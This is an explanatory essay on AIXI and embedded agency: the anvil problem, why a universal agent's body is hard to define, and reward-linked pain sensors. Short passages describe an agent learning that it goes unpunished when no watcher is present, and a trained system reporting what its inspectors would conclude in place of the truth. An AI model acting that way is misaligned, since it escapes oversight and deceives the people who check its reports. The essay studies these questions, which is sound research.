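# Telling a universal agent what its body is, and why designers use pain signals instead

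## What a universal agent is and why its body is missing from its model

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that starts with no knowledge of physics and does well in any environment a computer program could generate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can finish the calculation AIXI requires, but researchers use AIXI as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. A machine built to approximate AIXI would have a body, meaning the physical parts it needs to compute, sense and act, but AIXI's mathematical definition has no term for that body.

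On 29 August 2024 Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, published *Free Will and Dodging Anvils: AIXI Off-Policy* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post proposes a change to AIXI that might stop it from wrecking its own hardware. A commenter pointed out that pain keeps people from injuring themselves, whatever they believe about souls, and asked what AIXI would have instead. Wyeth answered that designers would ordinarily lower the reward whenever AIXI was at risk of harming its body. The commenter objected that someone would then have to explain to AIXI what "its body" is. AIXI considers universes with every possible physics and uses evidence to find out which one fits. Defining the body would require many facts about our universe, and the commenter thought that supplying them would defeat the purpose of having AIXI at all.

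Wyeth replied that anyone who builds AIXI in the real world has to specify a reward mechanism anyway, and that if AIXI has a robot body whose sensors supply "pain" signals, nobody has to decide what is or isn't part of it. The commenter was persuaded, agreeing that AIXI can receive such signals long before it knows what they mean and can learn to avoid them as its model of the world improves.

They agreed within a few short comments and skipped a good deal. To see what they skipped, we need some of the mathematics.

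### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each step $t$, AIXI sends its environment an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation (such as a camera frame) and a reward, which is a single number. The history before step $t$ is the string $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, and this is the only data the agent has when it chooses $a_t$. Its designers have to use the rewards to express what they want it to do.

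An environment is anything that turns actions into percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The environment can use past and present actions to produce a percept, but never future ones. Their simplest example has two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward that copies the action.

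In that expression, the environment predicts what is to the left of the double bar, taking what is to the right as given.

### The universal mixture

AIXI does not know at the start which environment it faces, so it keeps all the candidates and adds up their predictions:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of environments the agent considers, which are roughly the computable ones, or more precisely those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. $K(\nu)$ is the description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of $\nu$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, the length of a translator from one language to another. Each extra bit halves an environment's starting weight, so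 an environment that takes 100 bits more to describe than another starts with about $10^{-30}$ of the other's weight.

Evidence then shifts the weights. After a history, the weight of $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})},$$

so an environment gains weight when it predicted the percepts better than the mixture as a whole did. Take the environment in which the reward copies the action, and suppose for illustration that it needs 20 bits. Suppose a rival, in which the rewards are fair coin flips, needs 15. The coin-flip hypothesis starts 32 times heavier. But each reward that matches the action has probability 1 under the copying hypothesis and only one half under the coin. After five matches the two are level, and after fifteen the copying hypothesis is 1,024 times heavier.

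No term in the sum is negative, so for any environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$ the mixture gives the percepts at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives them. If $\mu$ is the true environment, AIXI's ignorance of this adds at most $K(\mu)$ bits to its total prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability, however long the interaction runs. In this formal sense, AIXI can do without prior physics. People who argue about the body also keep returning to description length because a body that takes many bits to specify takes correspondingly more evidence to find. The guarantee holds only if the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$.

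### How AIXI chooses

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps histories to actions, and $V^\pi_\xi$ is the total reward that the policy would collect on average if the percepts came with the probabilities in $\xi$. Many versions discount later rewards. For an agent that plans up to a fixed final step $m$, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, spell the rule out:

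$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that outputs exactly the given sequence of observations and rewards when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each such program contributes a weight that shrinks with its length $\ell(q)$. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step $k$ to the final one. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the final step, averaging over the possible observations and rewards and picking the best action at each step. The result is the best action for now, assuming the agent also takes the best action at every later step.

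That understanding causes trouble for a physical machine. The formula assumes that the agent will take the highest-scoring action at step $m$, whatever has happened to its hardware since step $k$. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's reference wiki, identifies this assumption as the flaw, because real machines break, have bugs and are modified.

The complaint fits older formulations better than newer ones. Wyeth and Hutter let the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one, which allows the interaction to end at a finite time. But ending the interaction is only one kind of harm. A machine with a cracked memory chip may go on receiving percepts for years while it takes worse actions, and a shortfall in the percept probabilities does not describe this damage.

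### What crosses the boundary

Demski and Garrabrant explain the arrangement with two characters. Alexei, who stands for AIXI, is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can physically affect him. Emmy stands for an embedded agent, which is what any real robot would be. She lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her decisions are among the facts about it.

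The line between Alexei and his game is called the Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Only actions and percepts cross it. For a robot, motor commands go out, and camera frames, touch readings and the reward number come in. The processor's temperature and the memory's condition don't cross the boundary, though if someone fits sensors to measure them, the sensor readings do.

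AIXI's hypotheses can include its own hardware as an object, in as much detail as the evidence supports. If the robot's cameras show its arm and the steel box that holds its processor, a program that predicts the camera frames well will contain some representation of both, and after enough evidence perhaps of the circuits inside the box. AIXI could use such a program to predict that a hammer will dent the box, or that a broken arm will stop lifting cups.

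No hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ can include the fact that the circuits in the box compute $a_t$. Each hypothesis has the form $\nu(e \,\|\, a)$, which gives probabilities for percepts once the actions are fixed, but not for the actions themselves. An environment program that simulates our physics receives $a_t$ from outside, inserts it where the motor wires run, and computes the consequences. It therefore cannot express "If that chip melts, my next choice will be a bad one", which is a claim about where $a_t$ comes from.

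*The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong dialogue, considers a sensor pointed at the storage cells that hold AIXI's memories. AIXI can learn to predict the sensor's output correctly, but it will still predict that its later actions result from updating on those memories, and it will stay confident that no blow to its body can corrupt them.

Computability is a separate obstacle. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis class, $\mathcal{M}$. A world that contained a true AIXI would therefore fall outside $\mathcal{M}$, and the guarantee about prediction error would no longer apply. A real machine would run an approximation, which an ordinary program can describe. This reduces the obstacle in practice but does not remove it, since an approximation may only have time to consider programs that need less computation than it does. Using an approximation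 also does not supply the missing probabilities for actions.

### The anvil problem

In a comment of 15 March 2008 under the essay *Qualitatively Confused*, quoted on LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl will sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Yudkowsky argued that this would happen because neither agent can represent the possibility that an outside event could change the structure of its own computation.

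The charge combines two claims. The first, that no hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ treats the anvil as a threat to whatever does the choosing, follows from the definition. The second, that the agent will therefore drop the anvil, does not follow from the first alone. An agent that has seen heavy objects break robot parts, and has received lower rewards afterwards, has a reason to avoid anvils even if it never suspects that it thinks with one of those parts. The prediction still has some basis, because AIXI explores when it expects information to lead to more reward later, and in some computable environments a falling anvil brings high reward.

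People still disagree about whether AIXI would destroy itself. Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted it would not, because people believed for centuries in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Wyeth himself thinks that the simplest version may well destroy itself and that a modified version should not. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical research, carries a version of the wiki entry with a note that such a change may patch the problem in practice.

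No proof has yet settled whether the alleged failures occur. Wyeth and Hutter tried to make them rigorous, concentrating on joint AIXI, a variant with the obvious repair of assigning probabilities to actions as well as percepts. They show that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which the reward copies the action, if an adversary picks the actions. But joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so it is unknown whether it would learn this environment. They also leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

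### Three questions and four views

Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together:

- What is the body? This asks for a description that picks out some physical things and leaves out others.
- Does the agent know that it depends on the body? This is about belief, and for AIXI the definition of $\mathcal{M}$ limits the answer.
- Will the agent act to protect the body? This is about behaviour, which depends on rewards as much as on beliefs.

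Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. A baby pulls its hand away from a hot stove without a definition of its body or a theory of how its thinking depends on its brain. AIXI could have a complete parts list for the robot and still have no hypothesis in which those parts compute its choices. And an agent that fully understood its dependence on its hardware might still sacrifice it if that brought more reward than keeping it.

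In the exchange under the 2024 post, the commenter worried about describing the body, and Wyeth answered with a way to get protective behaviour. That answer is fair, since designers want the behaviour. But Yudkowsky's criticism starts from what the agent can know about its dependence on the hardware. Wyeth said it was unclear whether AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts, though he thought it would under some conditions.

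There are four views on these questions. The commenter originally held that nobody can define the body without describing the physics of the world it belongs to. Wyeth replied that pain signals make the definition unnecessary. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents that can reason about themselves as physical things, and a third view, which grows out of this concern, is that no arrangement of rewards can replace that ability. Finally, Wyeth argues in the post itself that if engineers tamper harmlessly with the hardware, the agent can notice that the actions carried out differ from the ones it computed, and can infer from the pattern which physical events to avoid. He holds both the second view and the fourth, and recommends pain signals mainly for the early period, before the agent has learned enough to protect its hardware without them.

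## The view that a body cannot be defined without describing the physics

The commenter under Wyeth's post objected that nobody can tell AIXI what "its body" is without describing our universe, but soon dropped the point. The objection is stronger than that short exchange suggests.

Suppose a designer wants to give AIXI the rule "avoid damage to these parts" before switching it on. In ordinary robot software, the designer could write the rule using variables they had put in the program, such as the angle of the left elbow or the temperature of the processor. AIXI has no such variables. Its hypotheses are programs that need to share only the format of their inputs (actions) and outputs (percepts). One program may track solid objects in three-dimensional space. Another may track fields, or keep old camera frames and a recipe for blending them. They share no variable for "place", "object" or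 "matter", so a rule about parts refers to nothing until someone specifies which program or family of programs it is about, which amounts to supplying a physics.

### What a definition has to settle

Even with a physics to write in, the designer has a lot to decide. For a wheeled robot with one arm, a battery and a processor in a steel box, a definition has to answer at least these questions:

- Which matter counts? The arm and the processor surely do. The air in the tyres, the charge in the battery and the dust in the fan are less clear.
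- What makes it the same body later on? The robot moves, so a list of places won't do. Engineers swap the battery and over the years perhaps every other part, so a list of atoms won't do either.
- What counts as damage? A scratch on the casing is harmless, while the same scratch on the camera lens is not. Filing down a worn gripper removes metal and improves the robot.
- Where does the body stop? The robot may depend on a wall socket, a network cable, the wrench in its hand, or a server in another city that does its planning.

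The remote server is the most awkward of these cases, and a 2014 LessWrong discussion explored a more elaborate version. The commenter itaibn0 imagined one AIXI agent running on several machines in different places. The machines synchronise their data into a single stream of percepts, with blanks wherever sensors have stopped working. The agent can discover by experiment that it can no longer see or act in a place once its machine there is destroyed. itaibn0 thought that such an agent could respond reasonably to the possible loss of all its machines. Another commenter, lmm, was unsure, because the agent would learn that wrecking a particular building in New York turns its view of the city black, but might regard the building as merely another helpful ally. itaibn0 replied that the agent has fine control over its own machines but not over an ally, and that it should treat a perfectly truthful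 and obedient ally the same way as a body part.

The case is just as useful to someone writing a definition. Losing one of the five machines is an injury if the body is all of them, but more like losing a tool if the body is whatever the agent needs to go on computing. itaibn0 set aside the case in which someone cuts the cables, because the agent would then split into more than one. After the cut, "the body" might mean either half, both or neither. Even a complete physics that predicted every electron in the machines would not settle these questions. The answers depend on what the designers want to protect, so a definition needs their decisions as well as a physics.

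### Pointing to a cell and following a body

The Game of Life, a toy world devised by the mathematician John Conway, shows which parts of a definition take few bits. It runs on a grid, here 1,000 by 1,000 cells, in which each cell is live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Designers who know the grid and its rules can specify any one cell with about 20 bits, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$.

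Suppose the body is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Naming the cells one by one takes about 100 bits. If the designers' language already has a word for gliders, 24 bits are enough, with 20 for the position and 4 for which of its 16 possible forms the glider takes.

Either way, the description is soon out of date. After eight steps none of the five original cells is live, so a rule that protects those cells would protect an empty patch of the board. The glider is a pattern of cells switching on and off, and the cells themselves don't move. Listing its position at each of 1,000 steps would take about 20,000 bits. Under a much shorter rule, the agent looks every four steps for the same pattern one cell further along the diagonal, and counts it as damage if the pattern is missing.

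The short rule works only under Conway's law. Suppose a dead cell needed four live neighbours to come alive instead of three. No pattern could spread beyond the rectangle it started in, because a cell just outside a rectangle touches at most three cells inside it. Gliders would not exist, and the rule would indicate damage at the fourth step whatever happened. The 20-bit pointer would still pick out a cell, but the instruction for following the body would be useless.

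### Two programs that predict the same percepts

In the Game of Life example, the designers at least knew that the world was a grid. AIXI's designers don't know how the agent's best program will represent its world, and percepts alone may not determine that representation.

A robot stands on a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise, with a lamp in one of them. The robot can step either way, and it observes only the number of clockwise steps from its cell to the lamp's. Program A stores the robot's cell (2 at the start) and the lamp's cell (6), and subtracts the first from the second to predict an observation of 4. Program B stores only the distance, which starts at 4, falls by one with each clockwise step and rises by one with each anticlockwise step. Both work modulo 8, and they predict the same observations for every sequence of actions.

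Suppose cell 5 contains acid that slowly corrodes the wheels. In program A, the damage rule is easy to write as "the robot's cell must not equal 5". Program B has no number for the robot's cell, so the rule has no meaning there. Translating the rule into distances gives different results depending on the program used. In A, the robot is in cell 5 exactly when the distance is 1. Program C works like A but starts with the robot in cell 4 and the lamp in cell 0. It makes the same predictions as A and B, including a first observation of 4, but its cell 5 is at distance 3. From the starting point, A places the acid three clockwise steps away and C places it one step away, and no observation can distinguish between the two programs.

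The example depends on the acid never changing a percept. If ruined wheels stopped the robot, the distance reading would freeze, all three programs would predict wrongly, and a program with a sticking point at the right distance would gain weight. So AIXI can learn about harm that shows up in its percepts. The difficulty is worst for harm that hasn't shown up yet, such as a hairline crack in a memory chip, which is also the kind designers would most like a rule to cover.

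Some concepts do carry over from one model to another, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is certain. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the first agent knows only that the second's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The first agent can be sure that its own variable is computable from the second's exactly when its own meets two conditions. First, once the variable is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. Second, either part alone is enough to work the variable out. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks have little else in common.

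The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, so by the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits remain once the coin's bias is known.

By this standard, the outline of a robot's casing would probably carry over, since a camera on the left and a camera on the right each show most of it. The number of the robot's cell on the ring does not carry over, because no observation determines it. A hidden crack would not carry over either, for the same reason.

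Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that different minds tend to settle on the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out its likely meanings before they heard it. They expect such concepts to appear in systems that have to pass information through a narrow channel. AIXI has no such channel, but a physical approximation of it would, which is some reason to hope that the approximation's models would be easier to read than the ring example suggests.

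### What the physics adds in bits

Algorithmic information theory puts a ceiling on the cost of a damage rule. Let $p$ be the program that generates the world and $D$ the damage rule. Then

$$K(D) \le K(p) + K(D \mid p) + c,$$

where $K(D \mid p)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $D$ when it receives $p$ as input, and $c$ is a small constant. The reason is simple: one way to describe $D$ is to write out $p$, then write the shortest rule that uses $p$, with a short instruction for running the one and handing its output to the other.

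$K(p)$ is the part AIXI was meant to learn for itself, so designers who write out $p$ are doing the agent's learning for it.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, similarly splits the description of a human mind-state into a program for the physics and a program that extracts the mind-state from that program's output. A randomly assembled mind-state might take about a petabyte to describe. For a person who really lived, Leuenberger expects the two programs together to be orders of magnitude shorter than that.

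*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) gives rough figures. Hutter guesses that about 20,000 bytes of code could simulate the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. That puts $K(p)$ between 16,000 and 160,000 bits. Picking out a person within the simulation takes far fewer: about 75 bits for the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth, and 33 for one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, less than one per cent of even the lower figure for the physics, though this leaves out the code needed to recognise a star, a planet or a person in the simulation's raw output. Hutter notes that coordinates in space and time would also work, with a few more bits, but coordinates only give a point, and defining a body also requires a rule for following it.

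These numbers seem to support the commenter, since nearly all the cost is physics. But the inequality gives only an upper limit, and a shorter description of $D$ may exist that never mentions $p$. Swapping the two letters shows what it would take to rule one out:

$$K(D) \ge K(p) - K(p \mid D) - c.$$

This argument implies that $D$ is long only if knowing $D$ would make the physics much easier to write down. A rule about cracked casings and bent arms would hardly help specify physical constants such as the masses of the quarks.

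A defender of the view can reasonably reply that a damage rule $D$ is useless without a program $p$ for the world it refers to, so we should count the description length of $D$ and $p$ together, which is at least $K(p)$ minus a constant. This reply works if designers give a rule about physical parts to an agent that hasn't learned anything yet. It doesn't work for a rule about percepts, such as "the touch reading must stay below 200", because that rule needs no world program. It also doesn't work if designers add the rule after the agent has learned $p$ from experience.

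Even if defining a body requires describing the physics, the rest of the definition may be short. Hutter points out that a program for the universe doesn't predict anyone's observations until a second program identifies the observer and specifies where it is and what it can perceive. A program that predicts a robot's camera frames by simulating the world must therefore already locate the camera. "The machine around this camera" might then be a short description of the body if the camera is on the robot's head, but it identifies the wrong machine if the camera hangs from the ceiling.

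### Supplying some physics in advance

Designers could give AIXI some physics at the start, much as engineers do when they load a file that lists a robot's links and joints. They could pick a programming language with solid objects and three-dimensional space built in. Changing the language changes description lengths by at most a constant, so the agent could still learn any computable world, and the guarantee about prediction error would get worse by at most a constant. The commenter's claim that this would defeat the purpose of AIXI is therefore too strong.

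Designers could also supply the physics as data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show that the number of errors a universal predictor will still make depends mainly on the complexity of the world given what the predictor has already seen. Their example is an endless repetition of one image that takes about a million bits to describe. The limit on total errors is around a million before the first copy arrives, but once the predictor has seen that copy, the limit on future errors is very small. Textbooks and video of the laboratory might similarly reduce how much a robot has left to learn.

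Neither building in solid objects nor supplying textbooks gives the damage rule anything to refer to. A universal agent can ignore the built-in objects, and if a shorter program predicts the percepts without them, that program will dominate. Textbooks improve the agent's predictions but leave its internal variables unlabelled. To guarantee that the rule refers to something, designers would have to allow only hypotheses that use their physics, and the guarantee would fail if that physics were wrong.

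*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to a goal when the physics behind it turns out to be wrong. In one example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the motion of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, and its goal is no longer well defined.

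De Blanc also tested a repair on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that matched their movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the right end of the new corridor matched the right end of the old one, so the goal carried over, and the new middle cell was split about evenly between the two old middle cells. But the translation relied on the agent seeing the ends of the corridor, and an agent has no similar observations of the inside of a sealed processor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

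### Learning first and pointing later

Designers could wait to attach a damage rule until the agent has learned a model of its environment, because a rule written too early may lose its meaning. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent should first infer such a model and then compute the value of outcomes from it. The designers' goal must first be written as a set of specifications, which the agent matches to structures in the model once it has one. For the body, designers would let the agent learn physics under supervision, then find the robot in its model and attach the damage rule there. They would not have to supply the description whose length is $K(p)$, because the agent would already have learned it.

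Designers still have to find the robot in the agent's models. AIXI never settles on a single model, so they would have to locate the robot in every program that carries much weight before the rule could apply, and the leading program could change with the next percept. They would also have to understand these programs. De Blanc warned that programmers can normally read a model they built, but not necessarily one that an agent learned from experience.

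Nobody can run this test on AIXI, but researchers have run something like it on neural networks that learn to predict their surroundings. They usually freeze the trained network and train a small second network, called a probe, to predict some known quantity from its internal state. This often works for simple quantities. *LeWorldModel* (Maes et al., 2026) trained a model on raw video and used probes to recover physical quantities in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) did the same with a faster version of the model, recovering the agent's location and the block's location and angle.

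Probes can find parts of a robot's own body too. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), probes located the "hand" at the end of a robot's arm with a typical error of about 30 millimetres on one task. On a two-arm task, the error for one hand was about 65 millimetres. The same probes had slightly smaller errors on states that the model had predicted.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of learned model on deliberately simple systems (a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a two-jointed arm). They concluded that none of the three solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, though two could still score well. In most conditions, their probes read positions with 0 to 7 per cent of the error made by a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocities were harder to read, at 3 to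 22 per cent, and models that learned from images did much worse on them than models that received the simulator's true state. When the image-trained models predicted the cart and pole without further observations, their predictions drifted from the true motion within 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

In one of their controlled tests, they gave a system a perfect record of the cart's state and added noise only to its predictions of what would happen next. The probes still read the state perfectly, but the reward fell. This matters particularly for a damage rule, because a probe can show exactly where the arm is even when the model is wrong about what the hammer will do to it.

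A probe's findings also depend on what the model learned to predict. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that drag, the resistance that slows a moving object, could be recovered from the raw observations, but a simple linear probe could read it only weakly from the model's internal state. The same might be true of wear in a bearing. Even a readable quantity may be spread across many units. According to a survey of recent work in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026), Joseph and colleagues found that a model can encode the direction of motion this way, so that no single number represents it. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers changed a model's predictions by altering its internal state along a direction that a probe had found, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to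 attach a rule there.

*world2vec* (2026) takes an even more promising approach, using training objectives that are known to recover the variables that generated the data, up to a limited kind of re-coding, under idealised conditions. If such methods worked in rich environments, designers would have a principled way to find which parts of a model represent the robot. The pendulum and cart results suggest that current models are some way from this even in easy cases.

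Most of these experiments also used information that a designer wouldn't have. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained their probes on the simulator's true state, which gave them the correct answers. Engineers can get the correct answers for a real robot's arm by measuring its joints. For "damage to the body", they would need many correctly labeled examples, so they would already have to recognize damage when they see it. Labeling examples is still easier than writing a definition, because people can label cases they couldn't cover with a rule, but engineers can't label damage they can't see.

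Designers might then try asking the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can make a system report honestly on things its developers can't observe. In the paper's example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about them, including whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers can only reward answers about sunshine that match their own best guess. The paper proves that if those guesses contain mistakes the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will end up reporting what the developers would conclude. Even with perfect feedback during training, the result may be a system that imitates the developers, if they would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't favor any one of the equally capable systems.

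A robot trained to answer "Is your memory chip cracked?" could similarly learn to answer "Would the inspectors say that it is?" The theorem does not rule out training methods that favour honest systems. It also assumes that the developers and the system already share a list of variables, which AIXI's designers lack.

Finding where a learned model represents damage is difficult, and most difficult when the damage is hidden. Engineers may not need to look inside the model for damage they can measure, because a measurement good enough to train a probe is also good enough to lower the agent's reward.

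## The view that pain signals make the definition unnecessary

Suppose a thermometer in the robot's gripper reads 90 degrees. Engineers could use the reading to label an example of damage, then search AIXI's models for whatever represents damage. Or they could run a wire from the thermometer to the circuit that sets the reward, so that AIXI receives a lower reward. The wire makes the search unnecessary because every program AIXI considers has to predict the same reward, however it represents the world.

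Wyeth's argument for the wire starts from the fact that AIXI's designers have to decide what raises and lowers the reward anyway. A delivery robot might get a reward of 1 on every step that brings a parcel closer to its address. Once the designers have built the circuit for that reward, making it also subtract something for heat or impact takes little extra work.

Hutter described a similar arrangement more than a decade before Wyeth's post. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he imagined a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with AIXI for a brain. Its reward would combine its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. Sensors can supply the first part and people the second, and each detects harm that the other misses.

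### A person with two buttons

Rob Bensinger's 2014 dialogue on LessWrong, *The Problem with AIXI*, describes the teacher's part in more detail. Bensinger argues against AIXI under his own name, and an invented character called Xia defends it. According to Xia, Hutter suggests that a person watch AIXI and press one button to reward it and another to punish it. If the robot starts to lift an anvil above its head, the person lowers the reward a little. If it is playing near a volcano, the person rewards each move away from the rim. AIXI comes to expect less reward from anvils and volcanoes without needing to understand that they could destroy it.

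When a watcher sends pain signals by pressing buttons, the watcher uses their own understanding of what the agent's body is, so the designers don't have to write a definition. The watcher can recognise a threat that nobody planned for, such as a frayed cable, and can see that filing down a worn gripper is maintenance rather than injury.

The watcher doesn't have to be very accurate either. Hutter writes that AIXI can learn from fairly crude teachers as long as the reward tends to favour the right behaviour. Suppose the watcher presses the wrong button one time in ten. Each correct press favours the right rule over its exact opposite by nine to one, or about 3.2 bits, and each mistake takes the same amount away. If the wrong rule starts 20 bits ahead, nine presses are enough for the right rule to overtake it if the watcher makes at most one mistake, which happens more than three-quarters of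 the time.

But the watcher can only punish what they notice. Bensinger objects that AIXI learns from the button what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If a threat is strange enough, AIXI may predict that the programmers will miss it, and so have no reason to expect punishment. AIXI may also notice that hands move towards the button just before each punishment, and conclude correctly that nobody will punish it when the room is empty.

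In a critical reply to the dialogue, Abe Dillon asked whether Bensinger's parents had been perfect programmers, since they too could only teach him what they thought was deadly. That is a fair point about teaching, but a child is also punished by pain, even when the parents aren't there.

### Sensors wired to the reward

Wyeth's proposal gives the robot something similar. Thermometers, pressure pads and a battery gauge feed a circuit that adjusts the reward at every step, whether or not anyone is watching. One simple way to combine pain with the task is

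$$r_t = (1-w)\,g_t + w\,(1-p_t),$$

where $g_t$ is progress on the task, $p_t$ is pain, and $w$ is the weight the designers put on avoiding pain. If all three lie between 0 and 1, so does the reward.

Animals have a comparable system, and nobody had to define their bodies first. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses human pain as an example of learning on two levels. Death is a slow but reliable outer signal that, over generations, shapes pain, a fast inner signal that an individual can learn from. Animals with badly placed nerve endings presumably left fewer descendants, so the placement of nerves now reflects much about which injuries matter. A robot's designers would have to make such adjustments themselves, by studying wrecked machines and moving the sensors.

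People who believed in an immaterial soul could still feel pain, which weakens Hutter's argument that they got along fine with that belief. A commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves terribly. Some go blind from poking their own eyes, and others lose a leg after walking on a damaged foot until it becomes septic. Wyeth agreed that pain signals seem wise, and added that without them engineers would have to keep AIXI from harming itself while it learned.

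Pain has limits in people too. In the comments on LessWrong, the reader Peterdjones argued that pain is imperfect but good enough to stop most people from doing suicidally stupid things. Bensinger answered that it doesn't stop them from texting while driving or drinking too much. Where pain fails, he wrote, people depend on their ability to reason about death, and an agent without that ability would need a lot of ad hoc supervision. Neither of his examples gives a painful warning, and sensors in robots also handle such dangers badly.

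### Where the designers' knowledge goes

In the example of the robot on the ring of eight cells, acid in one cell corroded the robot's wheels without changing any percept, and a rule against entering "cell 5" meant different things in different programs. If the designers fit a corrosion sensor that takes 0.3 off the reward whenever a wheel stands in acid, each program can record the drop in its own terms. Program A can record that it happens in cell 5. Program B, which stores only the distance to the lamp, can record that it happens at distance 1, and Program C, which numbers the cells differently, can record that it happens in cell 7. All three additions are short and lead to the same predictions. The designers don't need to know which program AIXI is using, or whether it numbers the cells at all.

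The designers still had to know where the acid would do damage. They built that knowledge into the hardware, starting with their choice of which parts to cover with sensors. If a robot has sensors on its wheels but none on its processor, its body is in effect just its wheels. Pain signals do remove some of the puzzles about defining the body. If each battery has its own gauge, engineers who swap the battery also swap the gauge, and they don't have to decide whether the robot still has the same body. But a remote server that does the robot's planning is as hard to classify as before, because someone must decide whether to connect its thermometer to the reward. Peterdjones imagined an AI that runs on a server farm and acts through a remote-controlled body. If only that body had sensors, they would protect the part the AI could most easily do without.

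Designers also have to set thresholds. If the gripper's seals melt at 85 degrees, a pain signal that starts at 90 comes too late, while one that starts at 35 makes ordinary work on a hot day painful. Choosing 70 takes some knowledge of physics, but designers can set that threshold in a circuit without translating "seal" or "melt" into the agent's terms.

Designers also have to set $w$, which determines how much pain counts against task progress. Suppose a shortcut through hot steam gives the robot five steps of pain at 0.6 and gains it ten steps of full task progress. The pain subtracts $5 \times 0.6 \times w = 3w$ from the reward and the progress adds $10(1-w)$, so the robot takes the shortcut whenever $w$ is below about 0.77. Designers who want to prevent this might raise $w$ to 0.9. But then a step of lifting boxes that brings full progress with a pain reading of 0.2 adds 0.1 and subtracts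 0.18, so the robot gets more reward by standing still. No value of $w$ is right for every robot, because the right value depends on how much it costs to replace a scalded gripper and how badly someone needs the parcel.

### Learning what the pain means

AIXI prefers higher rewards from the first step, but it does not have to know in advance which events lower them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is at first uncertain about the reward function as well as the environment. It therefore has to learn to predict drops in reward, along with what happens in the environment.

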